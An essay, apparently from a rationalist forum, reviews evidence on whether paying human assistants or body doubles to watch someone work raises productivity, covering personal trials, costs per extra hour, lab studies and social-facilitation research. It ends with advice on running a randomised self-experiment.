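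All of his adjustments also favour the assistants. He removed nine hours of hackathon programming from the later weeks. He counted yoga and gym visits as productive, and he had exercised more while the assistants were there. After looking at his browsing history, he added an hour and a half a day of social media and YouTube to the later weeks. Each adjustment is defensible, and he thought the last one was too small, but he seems to have made them after seeing the unadjusted results.

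Berens could have made a fairer comparison within the month, between hours with an assistant watching and hours without. He spent about $5,000, which at his planned rate of $20 an hour would pay for 250 hours, roughly half of the 480 he had intended. The rest of the time he was out, or an assistant had cancelled. One Saturday, when the morning assistant didn't come, he slept in, skipped the gym, published a blog post and kept refreshing the comments on it until the next assistant arrived. He also got noticeably less done on days when an assistant spent more than three hours cooking for him in another room. This comparison would have avoided the effects of Covid and the hackathon, although cancellations and nights out don't happen at random either.

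One reader expected the effect to wear off after about two months, as it does with many productivity techniques. Another objected that the method works only by making idleness embarrassing, and thought this was why Berens's habits collapsed as soon as the assistants left. Losing the habits afterward matters less to a client who can afford to keep an assistant, but an effect that fades while the assistant is still there would matter to every client, and a one-month trial can't rule that out.

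Berens wished he had planned each day the evening before and told the assistants how often to check in. He had half-heartedly settled on every 30 minutes and often forgot to set the timer. He also never stopped to reflect. He had nagging doubts about some of his rules, such as when he could use his phone, but didn't act on them because he was always starting another task. Next time he would keep a weekend morning free to review the week. A thinking assistant should prompt that kind of review, but one who only keeps the client busy can leave no time for it.

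### What an extra hour costs

Berens estimated that he gained 57 productive hours from the experiment, which cost $5,000, so each extra hour cost about $88. The experiment was worth the money if an extra hour of his work was worth more than that. If the true gain was half as large, each extra hour cost about $175.

The formula leaves out the time spent on interviews, which Berens found a significant disruption. If they took ten hours, the cost would rise to $106 for each hour gained. The formula also leaves out a benefit, since some of the money paid for home-cooked meals.

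If an assistant charges $20 an hour and the client values their own time at $60 an hour, the client breaks even when the assistant adds 20 productive minutes to each hour. Berens's figures suggest that he gained about 14 minutes for each hour he paid for.

How much someone can gain also depends on how much time they waste. If Berens's 57 extra hours and his 2.8-fold increase describe the same data, he would have had about 32 productive hours in a month without assistants, or fewer than eight a week. Someone who already works 30 productive hours a week couldn't increase them 2.8-fold.

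Readers of Berens's account suggested cheaper versions. One assistant could watch five people's screens for $4 an hour each, or a group of friends could watch one another for free.

### Other people's trials

Vladimir and Hollerith, two LessWrong users, had tried the free version in 2010. Each could see the other's screen over the internet and sent a message if he saw the other procrastinating. Hollerith set a timer for between 5 and 11 minutes to remind himself to look, because otherwise he either watched too much or forgot. Vladimir reported several "clean" hours a day in which he either worked or left the computer, without needing willpower, though he worried slightly about becoming dependent on the arrangement. They were still doing it a month later.

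Hollerith's side of the trial was less informative because he had to use a borrowed Windows computer, and he knew that unfamiliar surroundings usually stopped him procrastinating for a while anyway. The two disagreed about why it worked. Vladimir credited shame, but Hollerith said he had never felt nearly as ashamed while Vladimir watched him as he had after watching a show in the middle of a working day. He wanted to make a good impression on someone he was just getting to know. That motive is less unpleasant than shame, but it may weaken as the two people get used to each other.

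Nixon, whose coach sat beside him with a spreadsheet, claimed the largest gain. He estimated that he was four times as productive with the coach in the room, 1.5 times with someone watching his screen remotely and 1.3 times when they only exchanged messages every hour. He paid about $600 a week. If other people see similar differences, remote assistants help much less than those in the room, though Raemon's good results with remote assistants are evidence against that.

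Nixon's numbers are rough, however. He says he finished in three weeks a project that would normally have taken four months, nearly a sixfold gain. He also made many other changes at the same time, including planning every day in advance, doing the hardest task first and setting deadlines. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes, which cost almost nothing.

The blogger Maneesh Sethi offered $8 an hour for someone to sit next to him and yell at him, or slap him if necessary, when he wasted time. The Daily Dot reports that the experiment lasted three hours and raised his productivity to 98%. According to the headline of Sethi's own account in VentureBeat, he quadrupled his productivity, which would mean he was normally productive less than a quarter of the time. He didn't attribute the improvement to the threat of a slap. Besides watching him, his assistant, Kara, gave him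 feedback on an outline and helped when he couldn't phrase a sentence.

Another LessWrong user was two weeks into a similar experiment when Berens published his. This user's assistant sat beside him for eight to ten hours on weekdays and wrote down what he did. Each evening he sorted the day into priority time, necessary busy work and time he didn't endorse. He was confident he was working much more, but he had no records from before he hired her. He also tried letting her watch his screen all day, but gave up after a few hours because he kept having to ask her to look away from sensitive material.

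Around the time of Vladimir and Hollerith's trial, a LessWrong user kept a public log of their activities, expecting to waste less time if other people could see it. The log helped less than they had hoped. They even wrote in it that they were wasting time and asked someone to tell them to stop, but apparently nobody answered. Being visible may do little if nobody is paying attention, though one of Berens's readers found that streaming their work online helped even with no viewers.

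### What self-reports can show

Raemon's "biggest productivity effect size" and the other client's 10 to 15 hours a week, both from *Bodydouble / Thinking Assistant matchmaking*, are self-reports too. Regular use is better evidence than enthusiasm after a first session, because a client who didn't benefit would probably stop. It shows that some people find the arrangement worthwhile, but not how much more they get done or how many others tried it, were disappointed and never wrote about it.

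People are also bad at judging their own output. In *I apparently got 50% better at my job last month*, Kuhn found from time-tracking software that he had spent 131 hours on engineering in September, up from 93 in August. He would have guessed that the two months were about the same. The difference was about 80 minutes a day, which was hard to notice because his working time varied by three or four hours from day to day. Someone who can miss a 40% increase could probably also believe in one that didn't happen, especially if they had paid for it.

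Surveys that don't recruit from enthusiasts report more modest benefits. Canu and colleagues asked 1,600 students at seven colleges, about 10% of whom had ADHD, about body doubling. According to Popular Science, the performance boost wasn't huge, and students with ADHD didn't seek out company more than the others. Students with ADHD were more likely to want company for accountability, while those without ADHD more often said it made studying fun.

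### Experiments with body doubles

Ara and colleagues ran the most encouraging experiment. Twelve adults with ADHD used virtual-reality headsets to build walls of coloured bricks that matched a pattern. Each worked for 20 minutes alone, 20 minutes beside a human body double and 20 minutes beside a figure they believed was an AI but which a researcher controlled. The order varied between participants, so practice shouldn't explain the results.

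Participants correctly placed 8.49 bricks a minute when alone, 10.82 with the human double and 11.06 with the supposed AI. The gains over working alone, 27% and 30%, were both statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences that large, and the two doubles helped about equally. A person controlled both doubles, so the experiment shows that people can work faster beside something they believe is an AI, but it didn't test whether real software would have the same effect.

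Accuracy was 87% alone, 91% with the human and 89% with the supposed AI. These differences were not significant, but participants felt more accurate with either double. They worked faster with a double, though their ratings of their own speed didn't differ significantly between conditions.

The experiment differed considerably from research work, because bricklaying is repetitive and the double was doing the same job with its progress visible. Several participants said the comparison motivated them, and one copied the double's method of building in columns. An assistant who watches a client write a proof gives the client no progress to compare with their own and no method to copy. One participant thought they focused better alone, and another preferred a human for studying because "AI doesn't care."

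Two earlier experiments found less evidence of an effect. *The Effects of Accountability and Body Doubling on Productivity* (Born, 2024) studied people with attention deficits and, according to Ara and colleagues, found no significant effect. Annavarapu's *Comparative Study of Body Doubling in Extended Reality* (2024) divided 40 people among four conditions: no double, a double in the room, one on a video call and one in mixed reality. Ara and colleagues say the groups' behaviour didn't differ, but with about ten people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed all but a very large effect.

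Schuenke and Moore (2025) also set out to test the practice in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Body Doubling for ADHD Using a Brain-Computer Interface*. Life Skills Advocate, a coaching company, summarises a 2025 study by the same two researchers and a colleague, in which 26 adults took reading tests once alone and once with a silent double while headsets recorded their brain activity. The results didn't differ significantly, but about 62% of the participants preferred having the double. Reading for a test is closer to research than bricklaying is, so this result is probably better evidence of what a silent companion does for a researcher.

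### Whether an audience hurts hard thinking

Psychologists have studied social facilitation for more than a century. Bond and Titus's *Social facilitation* (1983) combined 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. The presence of others made people faster and very slightly more accurate at simple tasks, but slower and less accurate at complex ones.

The effects in those studies were small and give no reason to expect a tripling. Other people's presence typically explained between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in performance. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.1 to 0.35 standard deviations between their averages (a standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another).

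Later work partly supports this. van Meurs, Greve and Strauss (2022) reviewed 82 studies of movement tasks with 7,008 participants. Observers generally improved performance on tasks that depend on strength or endurance, but results for coordination tasks were mixed. The reviewers favour the explanation that an observer uses up some of a person's limited attention, which would be a problem for a researcher whose working memory is already full.

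The famous experiments are less reliable. *Social Facilitation*, by Vaughan, Grady and colleagues, describes Robert Zajonc's finding that cockroaches ran a simple course faster in company and a maze more slowly. When other scientists repeated the study, the cockroaches were slower in company on both. A 2025 repeat of Norman Triplett's 1898 experiment, with more than 400 children, confirmed that children finished a fishing-reel task faster alongside another child. But the children were competing, so the result doesn't show what effect a mere observer would have.

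Research is mostly complex work, so these findings suggest that a silent watcher could make a researcher slightly worse at it. The experiments didn't test an assistant who also prompts. Laboratory participants have one task, so they can't spend the session answering email or fixing an unimportant bug. A client can, and an assistant could save the most time by interrupting that.

Suppose a researcher is distracted for two hours of a five-hour session. If an assistant's questions cut that to one hour, she works for four hours instead of three. Even if being watched makes her 10% slower, she gets as much done as she would in 3.6 hours alone. A 25% slowdown would cancel the gain. Someone who is rarely distracted has much less time to recover, so even a small slowdown could leave them worse off.

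This is also a reason to vary how closely the assistant watches. The researcher might want company for getting started, cleaning data and formatting references, then ask the assistant to look away while she works through a difficult argument. When she is stuck, the right question from the assistant could help far more than being watched hurts, but no experiment has measured that.

### Testing it on yourself

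A researcher can test whether an assistant helps her by running a small randomised trial. She could group her working days into pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which day she has the assistant. She should toss all the coins before she starts so that she can book the assistant, and then keep to the schedule. If she chose each morning, she might hire help only when she already felt like working, and the trial would overstate how much the assistant helps.

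She also needs to choose her outcome beforehand. Time on the original task is a bad choice, as her afternoon with the bug showed. She could log the whole day and count the hours of work she still thinks were worth doing. Since she knows which days she had help, a colleague who doesn't know could also score each day's output from 0 to 10. Before starting, she should try both measures on a few days she remembers as good or bad. If the results don't differ between the good days and the bad ones, the measures won't detect an assistant's effect.

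Everything else should be the same on both kinds of day. She should write a plan every morning, and on days without an assistant she should set a timer to remind her to check whether she is doing what she meant to do. Simple reminders helped in Choi and colleagues' experiment, so without the timer she might end up paying an assistant $20 an hour for reminders her phone could give her.

The trial has to be long enough to distinguish a real gain from ordinary daily variation. Suppose her productive time has a standard deviation of two hours from day to day. Chance alone would typically make the two averages differ by about 54 minutes after ten days of each kind, and by about 38 minutes after 20. A gain as large as Berens's, nearly two hours a day, would probably show up within ten days of each kind. Detecting an 80-minute gain would take about 20 days of each, and a 40-minute gain about 70.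 Pairing neighbouring days should help somewhat if her workload changes from week to week.

To check the result, she can randomly swap the "assistant" and "no assistant" labels within each pair, recalculate the difference and repeat this a thousand times in a spreadsheet. If only a few dozen runs produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. She should also compare the first half of the trial with the second, since a benefit that comes from novelty will shrink.

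Alternating days can mislead her if one day affects the next. If she is exhausted the day after a session, her day without help will look worse than it should, and the assistant will look better. A habit she picks up from the assistant will have the opposite effect. If she notices either, she can randomise whole weeks instead, though the trial will take longer.

Finally, she should decide in advance what she is willing to pay for an extra productive hour. Four hours with an assistant at $20 an hour cost $80. If she gets 40 more productive minutes on a day with the assistant, each extra hour costs $120, and if she gets two more hours, each costs $40.
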